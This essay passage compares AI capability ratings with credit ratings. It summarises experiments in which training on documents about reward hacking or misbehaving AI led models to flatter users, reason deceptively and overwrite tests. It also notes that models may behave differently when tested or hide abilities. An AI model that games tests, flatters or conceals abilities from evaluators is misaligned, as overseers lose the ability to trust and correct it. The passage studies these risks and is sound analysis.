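Hu and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested a narrow version of this idea in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They wrote two sets of artificial documents about reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing the task properly. In one set they claimed that Claude often does this, and in the other that it does not. Neither set contained demonstrations of reward hacking. Models trained on the first set flattered users more, reasoned more deceptively and occasionally overwrote the tests meant to check their code. Further training of the kind developers normally use removed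 the most serious behaviour, although some subtler effects could remain.

Tice and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying how much of the text described well-behaved or badly behaved AI. More text about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave more in test scenarios, while more text about well-behaved AI lowered their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not eliminate them.

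Because the researchers controlled the text each model was trained on, these experiments are good evidence that text about AI can shape how a model behaves. They are weaker evidence about the largest commercial models, which are far bigger, go through much more training afterwards and operate in settings unlike a written test scenario. The experiments also added artificial documents, so they do not measure how much harm the ordinary mixture of news and fiction does.

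In the training experiments, the text changes the model directly, without anyone acting on the prediction, much as Biggs's student gives up after coming to share a teacher's low opinion. By contrast, when a bank raises an interest rate because of a credit rating, the borrower's risk changes whether or not the borrower has seen the rating.

People can keep a score from causing harm by changing the threshold or the action that follows it, while a developer can keep training text from causing harm by removing some of it or adding better examples. Published ratings could eventually enter the training data of later models, but the experiments give little reason to expect that capability ratings would make those models more hostile. The experiments mostly tested descriptions of how AI behaves, whereas a statement that Astra can attack well-protected systems describes an ability.

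### Where the comparison with credit ratings fails

Ratings of AI models share the thresholds and conflicts of interest of credit ratings, and in both cases people's responses can change the outcome.

But a high AI risk rating usually leads to protective measures, which should make harm less likely, while a bad credit rating usually weakens the borrower. The AI rating therefore looks more like the sepsis alerts than like a self-fulfilling credit rating. A model also has no debts to refinance, so there is no direct equivalent of a downgrade spiral.

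Outsiders can also check credit ratings against a record of defaults. If an agency grades 5,000 companies and 2% of them default each year, that record grows by about 100 defaults a year. There are only a few leading AI developers, and they replace their models within months. If one model had a 1% chance each year of a severe attack, the attack would take a century on average, and the model would be obsolete long before then. Smaller incidents are more common, but they may be of little use for estimating the risk of catastrophe, just as late payments do not show exactly how often a government will default.

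The ratings also lack a common scale. An investor can roughly compare Baa3 at Moody's with BBB- at S&P, but nobody can convert OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity into Anthropic's CB-2 for weapons, or either of them into a number of arithmetic operations.

Outside tests can replace part of the missing record. AISI and Irregular could check Astra's cyber abilities in a few weeks, without waiting for an attack. Checking CB-2 is much harder, because no responsible tester would build a novel weapon to find out whether a model could help. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic lists this among the limits of its own risk assessment, along with the possibility that models have abilities it has not found. Enron misled its rating agencies with false accounts, but investigators could later compare those accounts with the money. If a model does not reveal an ability,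 investigators may have no comparable evidence until somebody uses it.
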